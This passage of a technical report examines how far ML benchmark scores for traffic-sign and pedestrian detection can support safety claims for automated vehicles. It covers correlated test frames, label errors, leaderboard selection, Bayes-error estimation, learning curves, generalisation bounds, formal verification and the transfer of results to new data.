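The committee and the human volunteer also misclassified different images. More than 15% of the committee's errors were on images of a single right-of-way sign. In about half the frames, the sign was so overexposed that its yellow centre almost vanished, but people generally recognise this sign easily by its diamond shape. In the group of signs with distinctive shapes, the best human made no mistakes and the committee misclassified 0.78% of the images.

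The result also depends on the available computing power. Each network in the committee took about two hours to train and the whole committee about fifty, which implies about 25 networks. A developer whose vehicle computer could run only one network could not count on the committee's score, and the single convolutional network in the same competition scored below the human average. The later entry removed this obstacle.

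### Pedestrians and other road users

Pedestrian benchmarks do test detection in whole scenes. The miss rate depends on the detector's confidence threshold, so their usual metric, the log-average miss rate, averages it over nine settings, from one false detection per hundred images to one per image. At ten frames per second, that range runs from one false detection every ten seconds to ten every second. A car could hardly use the upper end of the range, so the average may include settings that make the detector look better than it would be in service.

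Most rankings use a "reasonable" subset of the test data. On CityPersons, a collection of street scenes, this subset contains pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible, according to *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025). The paper compares detectors from 2018 to 2021, and the best one missed 8.8% of the pedestrians in this subset and 46.6% of those less than 65% visible.

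Scores on other datasets are better, but miss rates are still much higher for occluded pedestrians. Khan, Nawaz and Dengel (2023), in *Localized Semantic Feature Mixers for Efficient Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Driving*, report that their detector, LSFM, was the first to beat the human baseline in pedestrian detection. OpenCodePapers' *pedestrian detection on caltech*, a community table of results on the Caltech dataset, lists LSFM's miss rate as 0.87% on the reasonable subset and 19.5% under heavy occlusion. The best daytime entry in the final standings of Eurocity Persons' *Detection benchmark* dates from 2020 and has a miss rate of 4.2% on the reasonable subset, 21.6% for occluded pedestrians and 13.9% overall.

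People are still harder to detect in crowds or when occluded. *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection* (2026) cites 38.9% as the state of the art on CrowdHuman, a benchmark of densely packed people. In *Occlusion for Free* (2026), a detector tested on KITTI, another set of driving scenes, misses 3% of fully visible pedestrians and 27% of largely occluded ones.

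The human baseline for Caltech comes from *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016). Domain experts looked at single frames from the test set and marked each pedestrian with a line from the top of the head to a point between the feet. They did far better than every detector of the time. As with the traffic signs, they saw no motion, so outperforming them does not show that a detector is better than an attentive driver.

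Benchmarks for 3D detection usually report mean average precision, so there is no comparable miss rate. For example, Ceccarelli and Montecchi obtained a mean average precision of 0.889 for a lidar detector on nuScenes, with a tolerance of 4 metres.

These results fall short of what a car needs, judging by two example limits. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) uses an example in which the component may miss a stop sign, without warning the rest of the system, in at most 0.2% of images. If the same limit applied to pedestrians, LSFM's result on the reasonable subset of Caltech would exceed it about fourfold, and the EuroCity result for occluded pedestrians would exceed it about a hundredfold. In the BMW illustration, a single camera could miss at most 3 in 100,000 cut-ins. The same two results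 would exceed that limit by two and a half and almost four orders of magnitude, respectively.

These distances are rough because both limits come from worked examples about other objects, and the second applies to a whole encounter, in which a detector that misses someone in one frame may find the same person in the next. But the usual subset makes the gap look smaller than it is, and it can leave out people whom it is very important to detect. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* gives the example of a pedestrian standing directly in front of the car.

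### The rule of three

Suppose that a model has a better score than any of these and passes a benchmark without a single failure. Its true failure rate can still be above zero, and a short calculation gives the limit. Let *p* be the true probability of failure and *n* the number of independent test cases. The probability of seeing no failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is large, this result would be very unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which the probability of a perfect result falls to 5%:

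(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A perfect result on 300 independent cases supports a failure rate below 1%, and supporting a rate below 0.1% requires 3,000 cases.

If all 12,630 test images in GTSRB were independent, a perfect score would support an error rate below 0.024%. The best entry made about 37 errors, a measured rate of 0.29%, and the same kind of calculation gives an upper bound of about 0.39%.

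But the images are not independent, since each sign contributes 30 of them. The test set contains only 421 different signs, roughly as many as the car passed in under two hours of recording. If a model always got either all the images of a sign right or all of them wrong, the other 29 images of each sign would add no information, and a perfect score would support only the claim that the error rate is below 3/421, or 0.71%.

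The truth lies between these extremes. Let *m* be the number of images per sign and ρ the correlation between failures on two images of the same sign. The effective number of independent cases is approximately

*n*eff = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

| Correlation ρ | Effective number of cases | Upper bound after a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,630 | 0.024% |
| 0.1 | 3,238 | 0.093% |
| 0.5 | 815 | 0.37% |
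| 1 | 421 | 0.71% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the bound four times as high. The overexposed right-of-way sign suggests that the correlation is substantial. At the committee's average error rate, the expected number of errors in a sign's 30 images is 0.16, but this sign had about 15. Different signs are not fully independent either, because Stallkamp and colleagues recorded them all with one type of camera, in daylight, during three months.

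*Occlusion for Free* takes account of such repetition. It evaluates a method for recognising from a camera image that a pedestrian is partly hidden. Between 5 and 10 metres from the car, the test has 26 detections of heavily occluded pedestrians, but of only 10 different people. To calculate the confidence interval, the experimenters repeatedly drew random samples of pedestrians, keeping all the detections of each person together. The quality score was 0.917, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, with an interval from 0.843 to 0.971.

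Repeated frames cause more serious trouble if they end up in both the training and test data. The model can then do well on a test image because it was trained on a frame of the same sign taken a fraction of a second earlier. Stallkamp and colleagues therefore kept all the images of each sign in the same set. *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports 99.90% on GTSRB, but it used 31,367 images for training and 7,842 for testing, which together make up almost exactly the official training set. A random division of these images would put frames of nearly every sign in both sets. The 99.90% should not be ranked with the 99.71% on the official test set.

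Larger benchmarks help less than their size suggests. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents TS-1M, a dataset assembled from many countries and sources, with 233,611 test images. It covers 454 types of sign, so each type has about 515 test images on average, and rare types have far fewer. The dataset as a whole also includes artificially altered copies, which do not show new signs.

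A developer can also use the rule to work out how much data a requirement needs. Supporting a miss rate below 0.2% with 95% confidence takes 1,500 independent stop signs without a miss. Kläs and colleagues require 99.99% confidence, which takes about 4,600. In their own calculation, the component passes if it misses fewer than 149 of 100,000 images, assuming the images are independent. If the images came from video with 30 frames per sign, they would show only 3,333 signs. If failures on the same sign also always occurred together, even a perfect result would not be enough, because about 4,600 signs are needed. Kläs and colleagues mention such correlation as a threat to the evidence but do not include it in the calculation. For the BMW limit of 3 in 100,000, the developer would need 100,000 independent cut-ins without a miss for 95% confidence.

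### Errors in the labels

The calculation so far assumes that the benchmark's labels are correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, 2021) checked the labels in ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. They used an algorithm that compared the labels with the predictions of trained models and flagged suspected errors. Five paid workers then reviewed each flagged case selected for checking, and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three of them agreed with it. On average across the datasets, the workers confirmed about half of the suspected errors they reviewed.

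The average rate of label errors across the datasets was at least 3.3%. It ranged from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% in QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. In the ImageNet validation set, which researchers commonly use as a test set for image classification, 2,916 of the 50,000 labels (5.8%) were wrong. These figures are minimums because nobody checked the images that the algorithm did not flag.

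Wrong labels limit how precisely a test set can measure a failure rate. If a fraction *q* of the labels is wrong, the true failure rate can differ from the measured one by up to *q* in either direction. A model with a measured rate of 0.3% on a test set with 0.5% wrong labels could have a true rate between zero and 0.8%. A score on such a test set cannot by itself establish that a model fails less than 0.5% of the time. A perfect score would be a bad sign, because the model would have to reproduce every wrong label.

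Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks tended to reproduce wrong labels more often than smaller ones, and did worse on the same images once people had corrected the labels. Correcting the ImageNet labels did not change the ranking of the models on the whole test set. But if the share of originally mislabelled images had been 6 percentage points higher, a small network, ResNet-18, would have overtaken the larger ResNet-50 after correction. A developer using a test set with many wrong labels could therefore choose the less accurate model because it scored higher.

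Kläs and colleagues later accounted for label errors in the stop-sign test. They cautiously assume that every wrong label hides a real failure, so they add the label-error rate to the upper bound from the test. If 0.1% of the labels may be wrong, the component is allowed to miss fewer than 64 of the 100,000 images, instead of 149. At 0.2%, the label-error rate alone reaches the limit, so no test result is good enough.

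A developer can reduce this uncertainty with moderate effort by having people re-examine the images the model failed on and a random sample of those it apparently got right. The random sample is essential because when the model misses a sign that was never labelled, the benchmark counts the result as correct.

### The best of many entries

Developers usually cite the top result on a leaderboard, which tends to overstate the model's accuracy. Suppose that 20 teams submit models that all have a true error rate of 0.5%, and the test set contains 10,000 independent images. Each model should make about 50 errors, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the models' errors are independent of one another, the luckiest of the 20 will make about 37 on average. Other people will quote its score of 99.63%, although its accuracy on new images would be about 99.5%.

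Real entries often fail on the same difficult images, which narrows the spread between them. Repeated frames widen it again, since a single sign can change a model's results on many images at once. The two best results on GTSRB differ by about 31 images, little more than one sign contributes. The committee and linear discriminant analysis differ by about 480 images, which must come from at least 16 signs. The benchmark is therefore much better evidence that convolutional networks suit this task than that one of them has an error rate of 0.29%.

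A stricter bound can correct for simple selection. For 95% confidence that the bounds for all 20 models hold at once, each bound needs 99.75% confidence. This lowers the probability in the rule of three from 0.05 to 0.0025. Since ln 0.0025 is about −6, a perfect score then gives an upper bound of about 6/*n* on the failure rate, rather than 3/*n*. With 100 models, the bound is about 7.6/*n*.

This correction no longer works once teams learn from the test set. The GTSRB website showed teams their score and the images they had got wrong as soon as they uploaded their results, and teams could keep those results private until they had a publication to link to. A team could therefore adjust its model to the test images over several attempts without outsiders knowing how many it had made. For general-purpose language models, the test questions may also have been in the training data. The remedy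 in both cases is a new test set that no team has used to choose or improve a model.

### A recall of 98%

Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, try to calculate how much such doubts should lower a single score. They trained an 18-layer convolutional network on the GTSRB traffic-sign dataset, for a motorway pilot that has to hand control back to the driver at roadworks. The network recognised 470 of the 480 construction-sign images in the test set, a recall of 98%.

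Their method, subjective logic, divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With *r* successes and *s* failures, the three values are

belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2)

For the construction sign this gives 0.975, 0.021 and 0.004. More images would reduce the uncertainty. Herd and Burton convert the three values into a probability distribution for the true recall and report a 95% interval of 95.6% to 99.1%. But these limits correspond to 99% confidence. The standard 95% interval for the same distribution is 96.2% to 98.9%.

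They then discount this opinion by their trust in the model's calibration, meaning how well its confidence in its answers matches how often it is right. The calibration was good, with a belief of 0.995. They multiply the original opinion's belief and disbelief by 0.995 and assign the remainder to uncertainty, which rises to about 0.01. The interval now begins at 94%, so they conclude that a safety argument should assume a recall of at most 94%.

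The third step concerns how much of the operating domain the test data cover. Herd and Burton assumed several values for this coverage instead of measuring it. The lower limit stays at about 94% if coverage is at least 99.9%, but falls to 91% at 99% coverage and to 70% at 90% coverage.

Herd and Burton conclude that single figures tend to overestimate performance. Their results, which cover one model and one type of sign, show only that the figure used in a safety argument must be lower than the measured recall, because the true recall should be unlikely to fall below it. On a fair sample, a measured recall of 98% is about as likely to be too low as too high. How far to lower the figure depends on choices that are open to dispute. For example, the discount for calibration has the same effect as discarding half of the 480 images, even though the ten failures already include any sign that the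 network missed because of poor calibration. Herd and Burton say that further studies must determine how well their distributions capture the actual statistical uncertainty.

The discount for sample size, however, is too small. At 30 images per sign, the 480 images show only 16 construction signs. The ten misses could all come from one sign or from ten different signs. Even if the network had recognised all 16 signs in every frame, its failure rate per sign could still be as high as 17% by the exact version of the rule of three.

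### A claim that the score can support

Benchmark scores can still help a developer choose a technology, because at that stage the developer only needs to show that an adequate model is achievable, not prove the final failure rate. A score can make this more plausible if the developer states what it measures and how precisely.

The ISO definition of a claim that Burton and Herd use already requires this. A claim must state the limits within which a clearly defined property lies and limit the uncertainty about whether it does. "Convolutional networks achieve 99.71% on traffic signs" does neither. A developer could instead claim with 95% confidence that a convolutional network has classified cropped daytime images of 43 types of German sign with an error rate below 2%. The 2% limit allows for repeated frames and still holds if the real number of independent cases is close to 421. The developer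 would add that the benchmark does not test whether the network finds the signs, and that accuracy usually falls on data from elsewhere.

Whether such a claim is useful depends on the requirement. For a success rate of 95%, the figure in Hawkins's SR1, the rule of three requires only 60 independent cases without a failure, and many benchmarks are large enough for that. If the requirement is 3 failures in 100,000, a score on a few thousand images is far from enough to show that it is met. The developer then has to say which later tests or other parts of the system will make up the shortfall.

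A low score calls for an explanation but does not refute the claim. If the best published detectors miss a fifth of occluded pedestrians, a developer whose system must detect nearly all of them should name the difference in data, sensors or training that would make this achievable.

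## Can analysis show what a technology can or cannot reach?

A developer who explains why a new model should do better than the published ones is making a prediction. For example, the developer may expect ten times as much training data, or a sharper camera, to halve the number of missed pedestrians. Analysis can sometimes check such a prediction before anyone pays for the data or the camera.

Analysis can rule a technology out under stated assumptions, but it seldom shows that the technology will be good enough. The developer claims that at least one model within the project's reach meets the acceptance criterion. A single mathematical limit that applies to every model can refute this claim. To prove it, an analyst would have to show that training will find an adequate model, and no general theory predicts which weights a training run will produce.

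| Analysis | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes error | Labelled examples of the task | The lowest error rate that any model could reach with those inputs |
| Learning curve | Error rates of models trained on increasing amounts of data | A forecast of the error rate with more data |
| Generalisation bound | The size of the model family and the number of examples | A limit on the gap between the measured and the true error rate |
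| Formal proof | A trained network and a precisely defined property | A proof that the property holds for every input in a region, or a counterexample |

### The limit set by the inputs

Some inputs do not determine the right answer. A stop sign 80 metres away may be only nine pixels wide, and with a little blur another red sign could produce the same pixels. The Bayes error is the error rate of an imaginary classifier that knows how probable each answer is for every input and always chooses the most probable one. If *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the right answer is *y* when the input is *x*, then

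Bayes error = average over all *x* of [1 − max over *y* of *p*(*y* | *x*)]

Suppose that 10% of a camera's images of signs are badly blurred and the rest are clear, and that 3% of the blurred images show a stop sign. The ideal classifier answers "not a stop sign" for every blurred image and is wrong on 3% of them, so the Bayes error is 0.3%. If the requirement permits errors in at most 0.2% of images, no model can meet it with this camera.

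The Bayes error counts all errors equally, but a requirement may treat some errors as worse than others. A developer who cares only about missed stop signs could have the classifier call every blurred sign a stop sign. It would then miss none, but it would be wrong about 97% of the blurred images, or 9.7% of all images. A limit on missed signs alone is therefore always attainable. To rule out a technology, the analyst needs limits on both missed and false detections, like Hawkins's SR1 and SR2.

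The Bayes error is the same for every technology, so it gives no reason to prefer a neural network to a decision tree. If it is too high, the developer has to change the sensor or the task, because processing the same image differently cannot lower it. A second camera, or several successive frames, would give the model more information and could lower the Bayes error.

Nobody knows *p*(*y* | *x*) for a real task, so analysts have to estimate the Bayes error from examples. In 1967, Cover and Hart showed how to do this with the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new input the label of the most similar training example. With unlimited training data, the most similar example is practically identical to the new input, and its label is like a second draw from the same probabilities. For the blurred images above, the two draws disagree with probability 2 × 0.03 × 0.97, or 5.82%, which is almost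 twice the ideal classifier's 3%. For *C* classes and a nearest-neighbour error rate *R*, Cover and Hart's result is

*R* ≥ Bayes error ≥ *R* / (1 + √(1 − *C* × *R* / (*C* − 1)))

With two classes and *R* = 5.82%, the lower limit is exactly 3%. This limit can be below the true value if some inputs are more ambiguous than others.

### A feasibility test before training

*Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* (Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) describes Snoopy, a program that uses this result to estimate whether a target accuracy is realistic for a given dataset. The researchers built it because they had often seen users expect very high accuracy from data too noisy to allow it.

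When examples are limited, the nearest neighbour of an image is rarely identical to it, and comparing pixels is a poor way to find similar images. Snoopy therefore first converts the images or texts into lists of features in more than 15 ways, many of which use pretrained networks. For each conversion, it calculates the nearest-neighbour error rate and inserts it into the formula for the lower limit. It takes the smallest result as its estimate of the Bayes error and outputs "realistic" if this is no higher than the error rate the user will accept.

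The smallest estimate is not always the best one. Estimates can be too high because each conversion may discard information and because the neighbours are not similar enough. They can also be too low because the formula gives only a lower limit. In the experiments by Renggli and colleagues, the first two effects appeared to outweigh the third at reasonable noise levels. When they do, every estimate is too high, so the smallest is the closest to the truth.

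If Snoopy's estimate of the Bayes error is too high, the true error may be low enough to allow a target that Snoopy labels "unrealistic". The estimate therefore cannot strictly refute the developer's claim, although the true Bayes error could. A "realistic" result is more reliable in this case, but it means only that some classifier could reach the target. Snoopy does not construct that classifier or show that training would find it.

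Testing the estimates was difficult because nobody knows the true Bayes error of a real dataset. Renggli and colleagues therefore corrupted the labels by a known amount and calculated how much the limit should rise. If a share ρ of the labels is redrawn at random from *C* classes, then

new Bayes error = old Bayes error + ρ × (1 − 1/*C* − old Bayes error)

The calculation for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, uses the best published error rate, 6.49%, in place of the unknown limit for the original labels. With 20% of the labels redrawn, the expected limit is 25.0%.

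They did this at noise levels of 20% and 40% on six datasets of images and text, and also tested the original labels. Snoopy's estimates were mostly as good as or better than those from an automated search for models or from logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. Logistic regression was slightly better on two of the text datasets. Snoopy was also much faster in most cases. It took about 16 minutes on CIFAR-100 with one graphics processor, while adapting one network with one choice of settings took almost ten hours.

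Renggli and colleagues also used versions of CIFAR in which human annotators had mislabelled between 9% and 40% of the images. The estimates stayed within the theoretical limits, but these limits were very wide. For the noisiest version they ran from about 6% to 92%, so almost any estimate would have fallen within them. Snoopy's estimates were useful for most of another 19 image tasks with only 1,000 training examples each, judged against the best results from fine-tuning existing networks.

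Renggli and colleagues observed no case in which Snoopy wrongly classified a target as realistic. They advise more caution when it outputs "unrealistic", because the dataset may be too small or the conversions may have lost information. Snoopy therefore also plots how the estimate changes as it uses more examples. If the estimate is still falling at the end of the plot, more data may make the target realistic.

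These results are encouraging for a quick check, but they fall short of what a safety argument needs. Snoopy handles classification, whereas a car first has to find the sign in the image. Most error rates in the experiments were also several per cent or more, while the stop-sign example of Kläs and colleagues requires 0.2%. At that level, a conversion that loses a few tenths of a percentage point is enough to produce the wrong verdict.

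A developer must also find out why the estimate is high. If the camera provides too little information, the car will make errors on the road, whereas wrong labels mainly affect the score. Renggli and colleagues assume that label corruption leaves the most probable label for each input unchanged. The ideal classifier then gives the same answers as before, and its measured error rises only because more of the labels disagree with it. The remedy is to correct the labels, which was the main use Renggli and colleagues had in mind for Snoopy. In their trial, the user corrected 1% of the labels at a time and reran Snoopy until the target became realistic, and only then trained a compute-intensive model.

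### Learning curves

Even if the inputs permit an adequate model, the project may not have enough data to train it. Developers can estimate how much they need by training models on increasing amounts of data and fitting a curve to the error rates. A common form is

error = *a* × *n*^(−*b*) + *c*

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *a* sets the scale, *b* determines how quickly the error falls, and *c* is the error that remains however large *n* becomes.

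With *b* = 0.3 and no floor, ten times as much data halves the error. Cutting the error to a hundredth takes about 4.6 million times as much data (100^(1/0.3)). A team that starts with 100,000 labelled frames would need about 460 billion. A camera taking ten frames per second would take almost 1,500 years to record that many. If the floor *c* is 0.3% and the requirement allows only 0.2%, no amount of data is enough.

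Such a calculation can justify rejecting a plan that relies on collecting more of the same data. However, the result depends heavily on the exponent. The factor is about 500,000 with *b* = 0.35 and 100 million with *b* = 0.25. A different architecture, a better sensor or better-chosen training examples could also change all three constants.

The floor is particularly hard to estimate from small training runs. The table compares two curves, one with an exponent of 0.3 and no floor, and the other with an exponent of 0.337 and a floor of 1%.

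| Training examples | Error without a floor | Error with a 1% floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 10,000 | 10.0% | 9.7% |
| 100,000 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 100,000,000 | 0.6% | 1.4% |

On a test set of 10,000 independent images, chance alone typically moves a measured error rate of 10% by about 0.3 percentage points, so a developer who stopped at 100,000 training examples could not tell the two curves apart. Only the first curve ever reaches a target error rate of 0.5%, and it needs about 220 million examples to do so.

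Renggli and colleagues ran into this problem when they used a curve without a floor to estimate how many more examples would be needed to reach a target error rate. They tested it on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images. With 40% label noise, the curve implied that fewer than 10,000 additional examples would bring the error down to 50%, which they considered highly likely. With 20% noise and a target of 30%, the estimate was more than 260,000. They then set each target equal to the noise level. At 20% noise, this meant an error rate of 20%, although even the best published model would be expected to have about 25%. The estimates were still finite at both noise levels, more than 16 million examples in one case and more than 84 million in the other.

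They trusted neither figure and recommended extrapolating only by a small number of examples. A curve without a floor eventually falls below every target, so it cannot show that a target is impossible. Adding a floor to the formula corrects this in principle, but the developer must then estimate the floor from the same few measurements.

### How far the curves hold for driving

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has studied such curves on a much larger scale. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models to predict how a car and the road users around it will move. The data came from 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. The models had between 900,000 and 118 million parameters and were trained with seven different amounts of computation, the largest more than a hundred times the smallest.

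Their curves plot error against computation, which increases with both model size and the number of examples. For each amount of computation, the team looked for the best balance between the two. With ten times the computation, the best model was about 4.3 times as large and used about 2.8 times as many examples. A company that can buy more computers but not more driving data could not keep reducing error along this curve for long.

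The team measured error by cross-entropy, which is high when a model assigns a low probability to what the road users did. The error fell roughly as a power of the computation, but the curve flattened slightly, and a formula with a floor fitted the results significantly better. Baniodeh and colleagues think this is less likely to be due mainly to the unpredictability of people's movements than to the limited dataset, the simplified description of the scene that the models receive, and the large overlap between training examples. Each example covers 16 seconds, and a new one begins every 1.5 seconds. If unpredictability does explain the floor, no model with the same information can go below it.

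A developer could address each of these suspected causes, so the fitted floor does not rule out the technology. The same floor would rule it out if the cause were the unpredictability of traffic, so an analyst has to know what causes a floor before using it as a negative result.

A lower prediction error is useful for safety only if the car drives better. Baniodeh and colleagues adapted the models to plan the car's own path and tested them in simulated scenarios lasting 30 seconds each. They counted a scenario as failed if the car caused a collision, or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver. The number of failures fell as computation increased, again towards a floor.

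This is better evidence than prediction error alone, because earlier studies often found that models with better predictions did not drive better. Those studies compared models that differed in many ways, while Waymo's team changed little except the scale. But Baniodeh and colleagues warn that they tested too narrow a range of computation to establish a power law for driving performance. A parabola fitted their measures of the distance between predicted and actual paths better than a power law did, and the two curves would diverge if extended far enough.

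A developer also could not convert the curve into an injury rate. The failure count combines collisions with hesitant driving, so it could fall while the number of collisions stayed the same. The team also selected the scenarios to be interesting and varied, so their frequency in the test differs from that on the road.

The study also suggests how a project could obtain more data. The team trained some models only on the movements of other road users and tested them on the car's own path. Ten miles of observed driving were worth two to three miles of driving by the car itself. All the observations came from Waymo's own vehicles, so recordings from elsewhere may be worth less. Baniodeh and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Zheng and colleagues, who used 30,000 hours of driving and found significant gains from including more of the rare scenarios.

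### Generalisation bounds

Learning curves are fitted to measurements and can change direction outside the measured range. A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how far a model's true error rate can exceed the rate measured on a sample. According to *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024), the limit depends on the number of examples and on a complexity term that reflects properties of the learning algorithm.

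The simplest version counts the models in the family. Take one model that the developer fixed before seeing the examples. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, states that its measured error rate on *n* independent examples differs from the true rate by more than ε with a probability of at most 2 × e^(−2*n*ε²). But a training procedure chooses the model because it does well on the examples, so the guarantee has to hold for every model the procedure could have chosen. If the family *H* contains |*H*| models, the probability that the guarantee fails for at least one of them is at most |*H*| times as large. For this to be no more than δ, the number of examples must satisfy

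*n* ≥ (ln |*H*| + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²)

A network with a million parameters is small by current standards. If each parameter uses 32 bits, the network has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, and ln |*H*| is about 22 million. To keep the gap below one percentage point (ε = 0.01) with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the developer would need about 1.1 × 10¹¹ training examples. For a single finished model and a held-out test set, |*H*| is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so about 18,000 examples are enough. The first figure is so much larger because that guarantee must cover every model that training might have produced.

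With a more realistic million training examples, the formula gives ε = 3.3, so the true error rate is guaranteed to exceed the training error by no more than 330 percentage points. This bound is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Trained networks usually do far better on new data than such bounds imply, so the result does not count against the network. Theorists have developed other complexity terms to bring the bounds closer to actual performance. The classical one, the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. Newer terms are better suited to neural networks.

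Small models need far fewer examples. A linear model with 20 parameters of 8 bits each has 2^160 possible settings, so the same formula requires about 570,000 examples, which a project with a simple sensor could collect. Such a guarantee is another reason a simple technology can be easier to defend, as Burton and Herd found for the classifier based on stored prototypes.

However, even a tight bound doesn't show whether a model's error will be low, because it limits only the gap between the error rate on the training examples and the error rate on new ones. If the best linear model is wrong on 10% of the training examples, the bound guarantees that it will be wrong on about 10% of new ones. The developer still has to train the model to find out what its training error is.

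Aviation regulators have considered what such guarantees could contribute to certification. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight-control software, studied how neural networks generalise in a joint project that ended in 2020. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the development process that came out of that project and a second one that extended it. In this process, the developer establishes performance guarantees after training by evaluating a single trained model on a test set.

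This resembles the calculation with 18,000 examples rather than the one with 10¹¹. According to Cima and colleagues, the guarantee holds only if developers carefully control the procedure when they evaluate several models on the test set, the inputs in flight come from the distribution that the developers identified beforehand, and the model loses no performance when it moves to the aircraft's computer. An applicant who meets these conditions has a guarantee for a finished model, but there is no finished model to test when the applicant chooses a technology.

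An ε of 0.01 would in any case be too coarse for a requirement of 0.2%. For failures this rare, the rule of three needs fewer cases, since 1,500 independent cases without a failure are enough.

### Proofs about trained networks

A test set contains only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, but a formal proof can cover every input in a region, as the safety contract literally requires. Burton considers this impossible for the complete contract of a realistic system and expects developers to infer safety from several kinds of evidence instead. Proofs do exist, however, for small networks and limited properties.

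The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original design relies on a very large table of recommended manoeuvres, and researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace it. Each network takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five possible recommendations. Each has 300 hidden neurons and about 13,000 parameters.

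Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, verified properties of these networks. One property is that the network's score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit for every combination of inputs in which the intruder is far away and much slower than the drone. The verification program searches for a combination that violates the property, and proves the property if it can show that there is none.

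The search is possible because each hidden neuron either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. Once the program has fixed which of these each neuron does, the network is a linear function and the check is easy. But 300 neurons have 2^300 combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to try one by one. The program therefore works out which neurons can behave in only one way within the region, and splits the problem into cases only where it has to.

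Katz and colleagues proved several of the ten properties they examined and found counterexamples to two others. Another team reported in 2023 that it had verified a collision-avoidance network for aircraft and found that the aircraft did not turn away from an approaching intruder at the minimum distance. Random testing could easily miss such a case if it occupies only a small part of the input range.

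ACAS Xu is unusually well suited to this method because its inputs are physical quantities, so a condition such as "far away and much slower" translates directly into ranges of distance and speed. No one can specify in the same way which combinations of pixel values show a pedestrian. Burton and Herd describe the pedestrian as an emergent phenomenon at the level of pixels, meaning that the concept cannot easily be derived from pixel values.

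For image networks, verifiers therefore usually prove a more limited property, that small changes to one particular image will not change the network's answer. They can do this for networks with far more than 300 neurons. The annual competition for verification programs has included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. But a proof about small changes to one photograph of a stop sign does not cover other photographs, so it does not show that the network recognises stop signs in general.

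Since a proof requires trained weights, it comes too late to justify the choice of a technology for a new project. Published proofs can still influence that choice by showing that networks of certain sizes and input types can be verified, which is useful if the later safety case will depend on verification. A proof applies only to the exact network examined, so after retraining, the developer has to prove the property again and may find that it no longer holds.

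### Ceilings on robustness

Some networks change their answer when an attacker alters an image so slightly that people barely notice. A safety requirement may demand that a model withstand such changes. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) uses learning curves to estimate how much robustness is attainable on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker could change each colour value by up to about 3% of its range.

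The best networks classify nearly all the unaltered images correctly. Under attack, the most robust model that Bartoldson and colleagues trained was right about 74% of the time, a record. They fitted curves for the effects of model size, the amount of training data and the quality of synthetic images. The curves levelled off at about 90%, and they concluded that approaching this level by scaling alone would be impractical.

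By itself, this ceiling would have the same weakness as Waymo's floor, because it comes from extending a fitted curve well beyond the measurements. But Bartoldson and colleagues also showed people the altered images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too. Some of the attacks changed the images so much that the original label no longer fitted, so the model's supposed error on those images may be the correct answer.

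The human results make the ceiling more credible because they identify a cause. If a requirement specifies 99% accuracy against changes of this size, the developer should first check whether the altered images still match their labels. If they do not, the requirement is wrong, and neither a larger network nor a different technology would meet it. The 90% figure does not transfer to traffic signs, because it depends on the permitted change and on the photographs being only 32 pixels wide.

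## Does a benchmark result carry over to the operating domain and to the model that is built?

A published score measures one model on one set of images. A developer who cites it will have different images, taken by the vehicle's own camera on the roads it uses, and usually a different model. Researchers have measured how both changes affect scores. The change of data is easier to study because an experimenter can run a finished model on new images.

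### The same test set, collected twice

Even a careful copy of a benchmark gives different results. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They drew new photographs from the original sources and gave the labellers the original instructions. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period. They then ran dozens of existing models, unchanged, on the new images.

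Every model did worse. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points. The best CIFAR-10 model dropped only from 98.4% to 95.5%, but its error rate almost tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. The change in error rate is the relevant comparison because safety requirements limit errors.

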